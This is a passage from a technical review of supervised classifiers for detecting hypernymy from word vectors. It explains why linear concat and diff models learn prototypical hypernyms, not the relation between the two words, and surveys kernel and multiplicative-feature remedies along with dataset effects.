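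The two tests split their data differently. Shwartz and colleagues used a random split, so their classifier had probably seen "animal" and "weapon" in training and could have memorised them. Levy and colleagues used the lexical split, so theirs had not seen the test words in training. The classifiers failed in both tests, so memorising individual words cannot be the whole explanation. They also accepted crossed pairs whose category words were new to them, as would be expected if they had learned to recognise prototypical hypernyms.

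### What the classifiers looked for

Levy and colleagues examined a classifier's weights to find out how it recognises a category word. They used PPMI vectors with position-marked contexts, where each number in a vector corresponds to a particular word in a particular position. They trained logistic regression with concat on each whole dataset and listed the contexts with the highest weights.

Some of these contexts were specific to a dataset's subject matter. Others were general, including "such", "other", "any" and "kinds". English speakers use these words next to the names of categories, as in "animals such as dogs", "dogs and other animals", "any animal" and "kinds of animals". The first two phrases follow Hearst patterns. The classifiers were never given these patterns, but they detected traces of them in the vectors of single words.

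This fits the prototypical-hypernym account better than memorisation, since a word such as "other" can mark a category that was not in the training set. In a similar analysis, Roller and Erk later found that few of the words closest to the learned weights came from the training data. So supervised methods do learn something general about y, even if Levy and colleagues are right that they do not learn the relation.

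The finding also extends beyond type-of pairs. In the Turney and Mohammad set, y is often a quality or part of x. For example, warmth is a quality of a coat. Levy and colleagues noted that contexts such as possessives can mark such words. A classifier could use these contexts to learn that "warmth" is the sort of word that other words imply, without learning which words imply it.

### Is the information missing from the vectors?

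The three experiments tested trained classifiers, and Levy and colleagues did not claim to have settled what the vectors contain. They thought a more sophisticated method might extract the relation from the contexts of single words, but also that the information might not be there.

Their reason was the way vectors record a Hearst pattern. Suppose a text contains "animals such as dogs" and "fruits such as bananas". With position-marked contexts, the vectors for "animal" and "fruit" both record "such" one place to the right, and the vectors for "dog" and "banana" both record "such" two places to the left. These entries support (banana, animal) as much as (dog, animal), because the program counted each word's contexts separately and did not keep track of which two words occurred together.

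Other contexts do distinguish the two pairs. Dogs and animals both eat and go to the vet, and bananas do neither, so comparing the whole vectors should favour (dog, animal). Levy and colleagues tried a kernel that adds such a comparison to the classifier, but it brought only a small improvement. A classifier that uses similarity could still wrongly accept (penguin, mammal), because "penguin" shares many contexts with "mammal" and "mammal" is a category word.

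## Why can a linear classifier not compare the two words, and does adding a comparison help?

The classifiers that Levy and colleagues tested accepted crossed pairs such as (banana, animal) almost as often as true pairs. Linear classifiers do this partly because their score on concat or diff is the sum of one number for x and one number for y, and no choice of weights can make that sum depend on how the two words relate to each other.

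### One number for each word

With concat, the weights fall into two parts, u for the first word and v for the second:

s(x, y) = u · x + v · y + b

The first term depends only on x and the rest depends only on y. If we call these parts f(x) and g(y), the score is

s(x, y) = f(x) + g(y)

Diff's score, w · (y − x) + b, has the same form, with f(x) = −w · x and g(y) = w · y + b. The only difference is that diff has to use the same weights for both words, with opposite signs.

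Take the true pairs (dog, animal) and (chair, furniture), and cross them to get (dog, furniture) and (chair, animal). The two true scores add up to f(dog) + g(animal) + f(chair) + g(furniture). The two crossed scores add up to the same four numbers in a different order:

s(dog, animal) + s(chair, furniture) = s(dog, furniture) + s(chair, animal)

If both true pairs score above any threshold t, their total is above 2t. The crossed pairs have the same total, so at least one of them must also score above t. Logistic regression has the same problem because it converts scores into probabilities without changing their order.

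Suppose that training produces f(dog) = −0.5, f(chair) = −0.3, g(animal) = 2.0 and g(furniture) = 1.5:

| | animal (2.0) | furniture (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| dog (−0.5) | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| chair (−0.3) | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Both diagonals add up to 2.7. With a threshold of zero, the classifier accepts all four pairs. A threshold of 1.1 rejects (dog, furniture), but (chair, animal) has the highest score in the table, so any threshold that rejects it also rejects both true pairs.

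A linear classifier scores "animal" higher than "furniture" whatever x is. Viljanen, Airola and Pahikkala (2020), in *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models*, describe the same limitation in drug research. If a linear model predicts that one drug works better than another against one target, it must predict the same for every target. With diff, the model places the whole vocabulary in a single ranking and accepts a pair if y is far enough above x. This suits the direction task, since "animal" can rank above "dog" and "furniture" above "chair", but "furniture" will then probably rank above "dog" too.

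Vulić and colleagues trained a linear regression on concat to predict human ratings of entailment on a scale from 0 to 10. People rated (plant, animal) at 0.13, and the regression predicted 6.95. A low f(plant) would have brought the prediction down, but it would also have lowered the score of every true pair that starts with "plant".

### How much the arithmetic explains

By this argument, a linear classifier must make some errors, but fewer than Levy and colleagues found. Suppose a test set has n true pairs that share no words, and the classifier accepts them all. The n(n − 1) crossed pairs can be grouped in twos, such as (dog, furniture) and (chair, animal), and the classifier must accept at least one from each group, so its match error is at least 50%. If it accepts only a share r of the true pairs, the minimum is about r²/2, or 32% at a recall of 80%. The minimum can be lower when many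 true pairs share a category.

On the line that Levy and colleagues fitted, the match error at that recall is about 75%. So additive scores rule out a match error near zero, but they don't force it to be nearly as high as recall. To reach the minimum, a classifier would have to balance the two parts of its score, for example by giving every animal a low f to offset the high g of "animal". Learning that balance would do little to reduce training error when the training data contain few crossed pairs.

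The argument also doesn't cover every method that Levy and colleagues list under diff. Asym includes squared differences, and each square contains a product of the two words:

(yᵢ − xᵢ)² = xᵢ² + yᵢ² − 2xᵢyᵢ

Asym can therefore compare x with y even when the classifier is linear. The matrix method of Fu and colleagues can too, because expanding ‖Φx − y‖² gives a term that multiplies y by Φx. When Roller and Erk tested diff and Asym with no words shared between training and test sets, Asym had the higher F1 on all four datasets. The gain was 0.06 on LEDS and 0.07 on BLESS, but no more than 0.015 on either the medical set or the Turney and Mohammad set.

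### The same result in kernel form

Levy and colleagues reached their conclusion by a different route, through the way a support vector machine scores a new pair. It compares the pair with each training pair (x′, y′) and adds up the results:

s(x, y) = Σ c · K((x, y), (x′, y′)) + b

The function K, called the kernel, measures how similar two pairs are. Training sets a weight c for each training pair, positive for true pairs and negative for false ones. A linear kernel is the dot product of the two inputs, which gives

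K for concat = x · x′ + y · y′

K for diff = x · x′ + y · y′ − x · y′ − y · x′

All the vectors have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine. The concat kernel compares the x of the new pair with the x of a training pair, and the y with the y. The diff kernel also lowers the score if the x of one pair resembles the y of the other. Neither kernel contains x · y, the similarity of the two words in the new pair. As a result, (banana, animal) can score higher because banana resembles the x in the training pair (apple, fruit) and animal matches the y in (cat, animal), with no penalty for the low similarity between banana and animal.

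### Do polynomial kernels share the flaw?

Levy and colleagues added that polynomial kernels also lack x · y and "thus suffer from the same flaw". The first part is correct, but the second doesn't follow. A quadratic kernel on concat is the square of the linear one:

(x · x′ + y · y′)² = (x · x′)² + (y · y′)² + 2(x · x′)(y · y′)

The first two terms on the right each depend on one word of the new pair, but the third depends on both. Summed over the training pairs, it adds this to the score:

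Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ, where Wᵢⱼ = 2 Σ c · x′ᵢ y′ⱼ

A quadratic classifier multiplies each number in x's vector by each number in y's and gives each product its own weight. If the weight matrix W had ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the weighted sum of these products would equal x · y. The classifier can therefore represent a comparison of the two words even though x · y never appears in its kernel. Viljanen and colleagues find the same products of features from both words when they expand this kernel.

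A small example shows that such products are enough. If each word is represented by one number, +1 for living things and −1 for household objects, then the product xy of a pair's two numbers is +1 for (dog, animal) and (chair, furniture) and −1 for (dog, furniture) and (chair, animal). A classifier that uses this product gets all four pairs right.

The classifier is limited mainly by what it can learn from its training pairs. For a new pair, the comparison term equals 2 Σ c · (x · x′)(y · y′), which is close to zero if x resembles no x′ from training. A classifier trained on animals and furniture thus has little basis for judging (rifle, weapon). Cosine similarity, by contrast, needs only one weight, which applies to any topic. *Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines* (Blondel, Ishihata and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar point about kernel methods in general. The weight of a product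 is a combination of the products in the training data, so with yes-or-no features a product that never occurred in training has a weight of zero. This applies less strictly to compressed word vectors, which have few exact zeros. But two vectors of 500 numbers, the size Levy and colleagues used, have 250,000 products, and most entailment datasets have only a few thousand pairs.

The experiments fit this account. The classifiers behind Levy and colleagues' 0.935 line included some with quadratic kernels, which can represent a comparison, but evidently that wasn't enough to lower the line much. The line covers all the classifiers together, so it doesn't show whether the quadratic ones did somewhat better than the rest.

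Neural networks also have difficulty learning to compare two vectors. In theory, a large enough multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, can approximate any continuous function, including the dot product. Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) trained such networks to predict the dot product of two random vectors joined end to end, in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*. With vectors of 128 numbers and about 11.5 million training examples, the error was still more than twice what they considered a very significant difference. Entailment datasets are hundreds or thousands of times smaller, but real word vectors are not random, and their structure may make the comparison easier to learn.

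### Two kernels that include the comparison

Levy and colleagues tried two ways of putting x · y into the kernel. The first was to use diff with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives a high value to inputs that are close together:

K = exp(−‖(y − x) − (y′ − x′)‖² / σ²)

The constant σ controls how quickly the value falls with distance. For vectors of length 1, expanding the square gives

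K = exp[(2/σ²)(x · y + x′ · y′ + x · x′ + y · y′ − x · y′ − y · x′ − 2)]

(Levy and colleagues omit a factor of −2 when they print this expansion, and the omission would reverse the effect of every similarity.) The term x · y is the same for every training pair, so it multiplies the whole sum by the factor exp[2(x · y − 1)/σ²]. If x and y are unrelated, this factor is small and the score moves towards the constant b. The classifier therefore tends to give an unrelated pair its default answer, which is a rejection if b is negative.

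Their second kernel, KSIM, includes the comparison more directly:

K = (x · y · x′ · y′)^(α/2) · (x · x′ · y · y′)^((1−α)/2)

Here each "x · y" is a dot product, and the dot products are multiplied together. The first bracket is large if the words within each pair are similar, and the second is large if the two pairs resemble each other position by position. The setting α, between 0 and 1, balances the two brackets. If α is 0.5 and x · y falls to a sixteenth of its value and nothing else changes, this kernel's value halves, while the values of the linear kernels stay the same.

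The second bracket is a power of (x · x′)(y · y′), the Kronecker product kernel, which *Scalable Pairwise Kernel Learning with Stochastic Vec Trick* (2026) describes as the simplest kernel that models interactions between the two members of a pair. KSIM therefore allows interactions even when α is zero, so its gains may not all come from x · y.

The table gives F1 for support vector machines with each kernel, and for cosine with a threshold, when training and test sets share no words.

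| Test set | Linear, concat | Linear, diff | RBF, diff | KSIM | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.367 | 0.187 | 0.407 | 0.332 | 0.461 |
| BLESS | 0.634 | 0.665 | 0.636 | 0.687 | 0.197 |
| Baroni 2012 (LEDS) | 0.745 | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.859 | 0.788 |
| Turney and Mohammad 2014 | 0.696 | 0.694 | 0.691 | 0.641 | 0.642 |
| Levy 2014 (medical) | 0.229 | 0.219 | 0.252 | 0.244 | 0.231 |

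The better of the two new kernels beat the better linear kernel on four sets, but by more than 0.04 only on the Baroni set. Many of the false pairs in that set are shuffled true pairs, whose words are usually unrelated, so a similarity check is especially useful there. On the Kotlerman set, cosine alone did better than either new kernel. On the medical set, a different supervised method had already reached 0.324.

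Match error improved more clearly. The fitted line fell from 0.935 × recall to 0.618 × recall, so a classifier that accepts 80% of the true pairs would accept about 49% of the crossed ones instead of 75%. The 49% is still well above the 32% that an additive classifier could achieve in principle.

Later tests gave mixed results. Roller and Erk found that KSIM scored higher than concat on LEDS (F1 of 0.893 against 0.794) but lower on BLESS (0.488 against 0.612). A likely reason is that the false pairs in BLESS include many co-hyponyms, which are more similar to each other than true pairs are. When Roller and Erk removed similarity from their own model, which combines several kinds of evidence, F1 fell by 0.099 on LEDS but by only 0.003 on the Turney and Mohammad set, which has no random pairs. In preliminary tests, Shwartz and colleagues found that an RBF kernel performed about as well as logistic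 regression.

### Training on false pairs that look plausible

Another approach is to change the training data. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, used diff with an RBF kernel and added two kinds of false pairs to the training set. One kind reversed the words of a true pair, and the other replaced one word with a word from another pair in the same relation. A linear classifier can't make full use of the second kind because its score is additive. If the training set contains two true pairs and the two false pairs made by swapping their second words, the classifier must get at least one of the four wrong.

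They tested the classifiers on related pairs mixed with an equal number of random ones. For hypernyms, precision rose from 0.95 to 0.99 but recall fell from 0.92 to 0.84, so F1 dropped slightly. For pairs of a whole and its part, such as (airplane, cockpit), precision rose much more, from 0.13 to 0.95. With separate training and test vocabularies, the added pairs kept precision high even when random pairs greatly outnumbered related ones, but they greatly reduced recall. These tests used random pairs rather than crossed ones, so they don't show how far match error would fall.

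In a separate test without random pairs, where the classifier only had to choose among nine relations, a linear kernel did slightly better than an RBF kernel. This is consistent with the algebra, since a classifier has less need to check whether two words are related when every pair is related.

### Adding products to the input

Vu and Shwartz (2018), in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, found a simpler solution, which was to keep the linear classifier and give it the products directly. They multiplied the two vectors entry by entry and added the results to concat:

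(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ, x₁y₁, …, xₙyₙ)

A linear score on this input includes an extra sum, Σ mᵢxᵢyᵢ, where the mᵢ are learned weights. If the weights are all equal, this sum is a multiple of x · y. With vectors of 300 numbers, the classifier has only 300 extra weights to learn, compared with 90,000 for the products in a full quadratic model.

This is enough to fix the earlier example. Suppose the cosine is 0.5 for the two true pairs and 0.1 for the crossed ones. Add four times the cosine to each score and lower the constant by 2.2:

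| Pair | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| (dog, animal) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| (chair, furniture) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| (dog, furniture) | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| (chair, animal) | 1.7 | −0.1 |

Vu and Shwartz tested the idea on word pairs from BLESS, K&H+N, ROOT09 and EVALution. The task was to choose the relation for each pair, and every set except EVALution included unrelated pairs as an extra class. They also tried squared differences, which contain the same products.

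They used a random split, a lexical split and an out-of-domain split. For the out-of-domain split, they held out one topic, such as birds, kept another for validation and trained on the rest, repeating this for every topic. They added this split because a lexical split still lets a classifier benefit from words whose vectors are close to those of training words. However, holding out a topic doesn't by itself remove shared words, because "animal", for example, is a hypernym of both birds and mammals.

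The table shows the best F1 for each kind of classifier, without and with products or squared differences.

| Split | Dataset | Linear, y alone | Linear, without | Linear, with | Non-linear, without | Non-linear, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | BLESS | 84.4 | 83.8 | 89.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| Random | K&H+N | 89.1 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Random | ROOT09 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
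| Random | EVALution | 49.7 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Lexical | BLESS | 69.9 | 70.6 | 74.5 | 63.0 | 73.8 |
| Lexical | K&H+N | 78.3 | 74.0 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| Lexical | ROOT09 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 77.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Lexical | EVALution | 35.0 | 37.9 | 40.2 | 43.1 | 44.9 |
| Out of domain | BLESS | 70.9 | 69.9 | 77.0 | 78.7 | 81.5 |
| Out of domain | K&H+N | 38.5 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 44.7 | 47.9 |

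Adding the products helped linear classifiers in all ten rows, though sometimes only slightly. Vu and Shwartz picked the best representation in each row by its test score, so small differences are unreliable. The largest gains were on ROOT09, which deliberately includes crossed pairs. Linear classifiers without products did no better there than a classifier given only y. Adding products raised F1 from 66.0 to 77.9 under the lexical split, and raised it even more under the random split. An additive score has to fail on crossed pairs, so this result is good evidence that the lack of a comparison handicapped the linear classifiers.

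The results for RBF kernels also match the algebra. An RBF kernel on diff contains x · y, but one on concat does not. In the out-of-domain test on BLESS, diff scored 78.7 and gained 2.8 points from the products, while concat scored 69.5 and gained 6.2. With a second set of word vectors, diff gained 0.4 and concat 3.9. Multilayer perceptrons could in theory learn the products, but adding them still improved scores on the first set of vectors, by 10.3 points with diff and 5.8 with concat. As in the experiment by Rendle and colleagues, results were better when the networks did not have to learn the multiplication.

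### What the comparison measures

The products improve the scores, but mostly by providing information about whether two words are related at all. Vu and Shwartz calculated the mean cosine similarity for each kind of pair in BLESS:

| Kind of pair | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Co-hyponym | 0.426 |
| Part | 0.323 |
| Attribute | 0.304 |
| Event | 0.296 |
| Hypernym | 0.279 |
| Random | 0.141 |

The biggest gap in similarity is between random pairs and all the others. Hypernym pairs are the least similar of the related kinds, so a cutoff low enough to accept a typical hypernym pair also accepts a typical co-hyponym or part-whole pair.

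The individual corrections follow the same pattern. Concat labelled the unrelated pair (cloak, good) as an object and its attribute, apparently because "good" is an adjective. The cosine of the two words is only 0.195, and with products the classifier correctly labelled the pair as random. Concat also missed the link between "coat" and "wear", which have a cosine of 0.544, and adding products corrected that too. All six examples that Vu and Shwartz print involve distinguishing related words from unrelated ones, and none is a hypernym pair.

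On K&H+N, every method performed poorly out of domain. KSIM did best, with an F1 of 48.9, but it labelled every pair as either a hypernym or random. Vu and Shwartz concluded that it was in effect only determining whether the words were related.

The products can do somewhat more than cosine because each dimension has its own weight. But like cosine, this part of the score is the same for (dog, animal) and (animal, dog), so information about direction has to come from f(x) and g(y). The classifier can therefore check that x looks like a specific thing, that y looks like a category and that the two are related. The pairs (penguin, mammal) and (wheel, vehicle) might pass all three checks, although neither is a case of hypernymy.

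Most crossed pairs, such as (rifle, animal), join words from different topics, so a classifier can reject them just by detecting that the words are unrelated. A low match error on the crossed-pair test therefore doesn't show that a classifier has learned entailment.

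## If the classifiers do not learn the relation, what do they learn?

Even a classifier that accepts (rifle, animal) must have learned something, because it scores far above chance on ordinary test pairs. It may have memorised particular words, and accept "animal" as a category only because "animal" was one in training. It may have learned a property that category words share, which it can recognise in words it has never seen. Or it may have learned the relation itself. These explanations lead to different predictions:

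| What the classifier learns | Result on words not in training | Result on crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | No better than chance | Accepts them if y was a category in training |
| A property of single words | Above chance | Accepts most of them |
| The relation | Above chance | Rejects them |

A classifier can do more than one of these at once, so the evidence has to show how much each contributes.

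### How much is memorisation?

Classifiers memorise when the training data make it possible. On BLESS, a lookup table and a classifier with random vectors did about as well as classifiers with real vectors. Santus, Lenci and colleagues (2016), in *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations*, found signs of memorisation even in a system that doesn't use word vectors as input. Their system, ROOT9, describes each word pair with nine numbers. Eight measure a property of one word, such as its frequency or how varied its contexts are, and only one measures how much the two words' contexts overlap. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, sorts the pairs into hypernyms, co-hyponyms and random pairs. It reached an F1 of 90.7% on 9,600 pairs.

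Logistic regression with the same nine numbers reached only 73.0%. On the hypernym task that Weeds and colleagues made from BLESS, the forest scored 94.6% and logistic regression 65.5%. But on the WordNet pairs, where each word appears at most once in each position, the forest scored 69.8% and logistic regression 68.8%. Santus and colleagues suggest that the forest may be better at learning which words appear in which position in the training data. This is plausible because a decision tree can split on exact values, and a word's exact frequency identifies it almost as well as its spelling does.

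A larger experiment gives a better idea of how well classifiers do without familiar words. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection*, Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan collected 70,679 pairs from WordNet and three other resources, with four false pairs for each true one. The words in the false pairs are related too, so a program can't succeed just by rejecting unrelated words. The best classifier using word vectors, a support vector machine with concat, had an F1 of 0.746 under a random split and 0.637 under a lexical split. Accepting every pair would score about 0.33, so the classifier kept most of its advantage over that baseline under the lexical split.

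Memorisation may not explain all of the fall either. The lexical split had fewer than half as many training pairs (20,335 instead of 49,475), and its test pairs also seem to have been harder. SLQS, a measure that compares how general the two words' contexts are, learns no weights for individual words. Its F1 still fell by 0.125, slightly more than the classifier's.

Familiar words mattered more when Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan added the vectors for x and y to a neural network trained on the phrases that connect the two words in text. The vectors raised F1 by 0.140 under the random split but by only 0.040 under the lexical split, so much of their contribution seems to have depended on words the network had seen in training.

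Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan argue that this kind of knowledge is useful because, in most applications, x or y will have appeared in the training data, and it helps to know the "prior probability" that a word is a hypernym. This prior does help if the new pairs resemble the training pairs. But if a program had to check every noun in English against "animal", a prior learned from a dataset where nearly all pairs with "animal" are true would produce mostly errors.

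### What the learned weights resemble

A linear classifier on concat has separate weights for x and y. Roller and Erk examined the y weights of trained classifiers to find the property that category words share.

Roller and Erk made their word vectors with SVD, which produces a vector of 300 numbers for every word and every context. The weights for y have the same length, so Roller and Erk could use cosine to find the words and contexts closest to them. The contexts were grammatical and included any connecting words, so in "animals such as cats", "animal" has the context "such as cat".

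| Training set | Closest words | "Such as" or "including" among the six closest contexts | Examples of these contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDS | material, structure, object, process, activity | 2 | such as animal, such as pot |
| BLESS | goods, lifeform, item, equipment, herbivore | 6 | such as submarine, such as seal |
| Medical | item, unlockable, succor, team-up, non-essential | 6 | such as tooth, including skin |
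| Turney and Mohammad | sensitiveness, tactility, palate, stiffness, content | 1 | such as honey |

Few of the closest words came from the training data. Roller and Erk took this as evidence against simple memorisation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the weights of a linear classifier are typically a weighted sum of the training vectors. A sum of the vectors for "bird", "tool" and "vehicle" could easily lie closest to a word that was not in the data.

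On BLESS and the medical set, all six contexts are parts of Hearst patterns, and similar contexts filled most of the next 30 to 50 places. The classifiers found them using only word vectors and yes-or-no labels. So the weights for y detect words that often come before "such as" or "including", whatever words follow.

The patterns were less prominent on the other two sets, for different reasons. LEDS uses the same words in its true and false pairs, which makes it harder to learn what a category word looks like. Roller and Erk suspected that the Turney and Mohammad set mixes too many kinds of entailment, such as honey implying sweetness. When they retrained the classifier with only the type-of pairs labelled as true, "such as" contexts ranked highest. A few dataset-specific contexts, including "retailer of", also appeared because the set contains many consumer goods.

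Levy and colleagues had found only fainter traces of these patterns, for example the single word "such". Their vectors kept a separate number for each context, so a classifier could not easily generalise from one context to similar ones. Roller and colleagues had found none in 2014, using vectors that recorded nearby words but not grammatical relations. What a classifier learns about category words therefore depends partly on how the vectors record context.

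### A model built from category detectors

Roller and Erk then built a model that uses several of these detectors. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on concat and take its weights for y, scaled to length 1, as a detector p.
2. Use p to calculate four numbers for each pair.
3. Remove p from every word vector, scale the vectors back to length 1, and start again.

The third step uses vector rejection, which subtracts the part of a vector that points in the direction of p:

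new x = x − (x · p) p

Suppose p is (0.6, 0.8) and a word's vector is (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.96, and subtracting 0.96 × p from the word's vector leaves (0.224, −0.168). Scaling this to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with p is zero, so the next classifier has to use a different signal.

The four numbers for each pair are:

- x · y, the similarity of the two words;
- y · p, how much y looks like a category;
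- x · p, how much x looks like a category;
- (y − x) · p, the difference between those two scores.

After up to six rounds, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel uses all the numbers to make the final decision. It can accept (cat, animal) because the words are similar and "animal" looks like a category while "cat" does not.

Roller and Erk intended the difference to represent distributional inclusion, following the earlier argument by Roller and colleagues that subtracting one vector from the other shows how well each dimension fits the inclusion hypothesis. But (y − x) · p equals y · p minus x · p, so it adds no new information. It can change the result only because an RBF kernel uses distances, which change when a feature is added. x · y is the only feature that compares the two words' whole vectors.

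Roller and Erk wanted to test the model on new words without discarding half the data. They had also noticed that results from a single lexical split could vary considerably with the random seed. They therefore divided the x words into 20 groups and tested on all the pairs from one group at a time, after removing every training pair that shared a word with the test pairs. Each pair was in a test set exactly once.

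The table gives mean F1. The first row is calculated from the share of true pairs in each dataset.

| Method | LEDS | BLESS | Medical | Turney and Mohammad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every pair | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Cosine | 0.787 | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.676 |
| Concat | 0.794 | 0.612 | 0.218 | 0.693 |
| Diff | 0.805 | 0.440 | 0.195 | 0.665 |
| Asym | 0.865 | 0.510 | 0.210 | 0.671 |
| Concat and diff | 0.801 | 0.604 | 0.224 | 0.703 |
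| Concat and Asym | 0.843 | 0.631 | 0.240 | 0.701 |
| RBF kernel | 0.779 | 0.574 | 0.215 | 0.705 |
| KSIM | 0.893 | 0.488 | 0.224 | 0.707 |
| Full model | 0.901 | 0.631 | 0.260 | 0.697 |

Concat's score on BLESS is strong evidence that classifiers learn a property of single words. No test word was in the training data, and a linear classifier on concat can't compare x with y, yet it scored 0.612, about three times as high as cosine.

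LEDS is a weak counterexample, even though its shuffled pairs contain the same category words as its true pairs. A third of the true pairs also appear in reverse as false pairs, and a classifier that rejected only these reversed pairs, because their words are in the wrong positions, would have an F1 of 0.75. The scores on the Turney and Mohammad set show very little, because every method scores within 0.05 of a classifier that accepts every pair.

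The full model did significantly better than concat on LEDS, BLESS and the medical set, and than KSIM on BLESS and the medical set. However, the much simpler combination of concat and Asym matched it on BLESS.

Roller and Erk also measured how much F1 fell on their validation data when they left out each kind of information:

| Left out | LEDS | BLESS | Medical | Turney and Mohammad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
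| Similarity, x · y | 0.099 | 0.061 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| Detector scores, y · p and x · p | −0.008 | 0.136 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Difference, (y − x) · p | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.001 |

The detector scores mattered most on BLESS, where the "such as" contexts were also strongest. On LEDS the model did slightly better without the scores. These figures may understate the detectors' value, because the model still had the difference between the two scores when the scores were removed. Likewise, the model could still calculate the difference from the scores when the difference was removed, so the small losses in the last row are poor evidence for the inclusion hypothesis, although Roller and Erk cite them in its support.

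Extra rounds improved the score a little on LEDS and more on BLESS and the Turney and Mohammad set, but lowered it on the medical set. On BLESS, the contexts closest to the first detector were mostly "such as" followed by an object or vehicle, like "ship", "plane" or "box". In the second round, they mainly involved animals, as in "including snail" and "such as mollusc". By the fourth, they included "victorious" and "finale", which have no obvious connection with categories. The first two detectors seem to test separately for categories of objects and categories of animals, both prominent topics in BLESS, rather than for category words in general.

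### Regions of similar words

In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz and colleagues give a similar explanation for success on new words. They trained logistic regression to separate hypernyms from one other relation at a time. On BLESS, the average precision over the 100 highest-ranked pairs was at least 0.995 for every relation. On the WordNet pairs from Weeds and colleagues, which leave little to memorise, it was 0.873. Half of those pairs are hypernym pairs, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. The reported scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best combination of vectors and settings for each test.

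Shwartz and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a lexical split and, unlike Levy and colleagues, found no dramatic fall in performance. They attribute the difference to the amount of training data. Levy and colleagues had about 25% of their original pairs left for training, while Shwartz and colleagues had about 63%, which left only about 7% for testing. They give no scores for this run, so it is hard to know how much performance fell.

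Researchers have suggested that the classifiers learn which regions of the vector space contain category words. This would explain how a classifier trained on "device" can recognise "appliance".

Learning regions falls between memorising words and learning a general property. A classifier that has learned only the region around "device" should fail on birds or vegetables, while one that detects "such as" contexts could succeed on any topic. Vu and Shwartz held out whole topics partly to test this. On BLESS, a linear classifier with concat scored 70.6 under the lexical split and 69.9 on held-out topics, so having similar words in training seems to have helped very little. But those scores don't show how well category detection transfers between topics, because they cover all the relations in BLESS and only about 5% of the pairs are hypernyms.

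### Does anything relate x to y?

Success on new words rules out pure memorisation, but it doesn't show that a classifier compares x with y. When Shwartz and colleagues added 139 crossed pairs to BLESS, their classifier accepted 121 of them. The y words in the accepted pairs were general words that appear in many true pairs, such as "animal", "object" and "vehicle".

Average precision fell to 0.575, close to the score expected if the classifier could not distinguish true pairs from crossed ones. Ranking the test set's 150 or so true pairs and the 121 accepted crossed pairs at the top in random order would have given about 0.56. The classifier could hardly rank (rifle, weapon) above (rifle, animal), so raising its threshold would not have been enough to fix the errors.

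An unsupervised measure did not have this problem. Shwartz and colleagues used cosWeeds, which combines cosine similarity with the extent to which y's contexts include x's. Its average precision rose from 0.818 to 0.882 when they added the crossed pairs. Adding false pairs can't change the scores of the true ones, so the rise doesn't mean the measure improved, and it may be a side effect of counting only the top 100. The important result is that average precision did not fall, because most crossed pairs join unrelated words and cosWeeds gives such pairs low scores.

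Santus and colleagues had run a similar test on ROOT9, with 3,200 true pairs and 3,200 crossed ones. When the crossed pairs used the same words as the true pairs in training, ROOT9 accepted up to 100% of them. Santus and colleagues then added the crossed pairs to the training data, labelled as random. Overall F1 fell from 90.7% to 84%, but ROOT9 accepted only 576 of the 6,400 random and crossed pairs as hypernyms, and so at most 18% of the crossed pairs. The category words now occurred equally often in true and crossed pairs, so the category word alone could no longer separate them. ROOT9 probably relied more on the overlap between the two words' contexts.

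Methods that predict a degree of entailment can also ignore x, the first word of the pair. In the test by Vulić and colleagues, one regression model gave (plant, animal) 6.95 and (mammal, animal) only 7.14, although people rated the second pair at 10.

Supervised classifiers therefore do more than memorise words. They also learn properties of category words that carry over to new words, and with suitable vectors those properties include traces of Hearst patterns. But the standard classifiers on concat and diff do not learn how x relates to y. Linear ones cannot compare the two words, and the non-linear ones that Levy and colleagues tested did not compare them well enough to reject most crossed pairs. KSIM, the full model by Roller and Erk and the retrained ROOT9 do compare x with y, but mainly by checking whether they are similar.

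Similarity between two words can't show which one is the category, so a test for hypernymy also needs reversed pairs. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) applies such a test to language models and finds a bias towards hypernymy over its reverse.

Giving a classifier better comparisons may not be enough either. Shwartz and colleagues trained a classifier on the scores of many unsupervised measures, most of which compare x with y. It performed well on the dataset it was trained for, but its performance "dropped dramatically" on a different one. They suspected that the datasets caused the drop, since all of them were somewhat artificial and biased.

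## How far do the datasets and the train/test splits decide the results?

A classifier's score depends heavily on which false pairs it has to reject. Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, give an example from a related task, deciding whether a named entity belongs to a category (for example, whether Mumbai is a city). They changed only the false pairs and kept the true pairs, word vectors and training methods the same. Half the pairs in each set were true, and no test word appeared in training. The table gives F1 scores with concat.

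| False pairs | Example | Accept every pair | Logistic regression | Neural network, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | (city, Mumbai) | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Two names | (Mumbai, Vicksburg) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Wrong category, any topic | (Mumbai, statesman) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Wrong category, similar topic | (Mumbai, residential area) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

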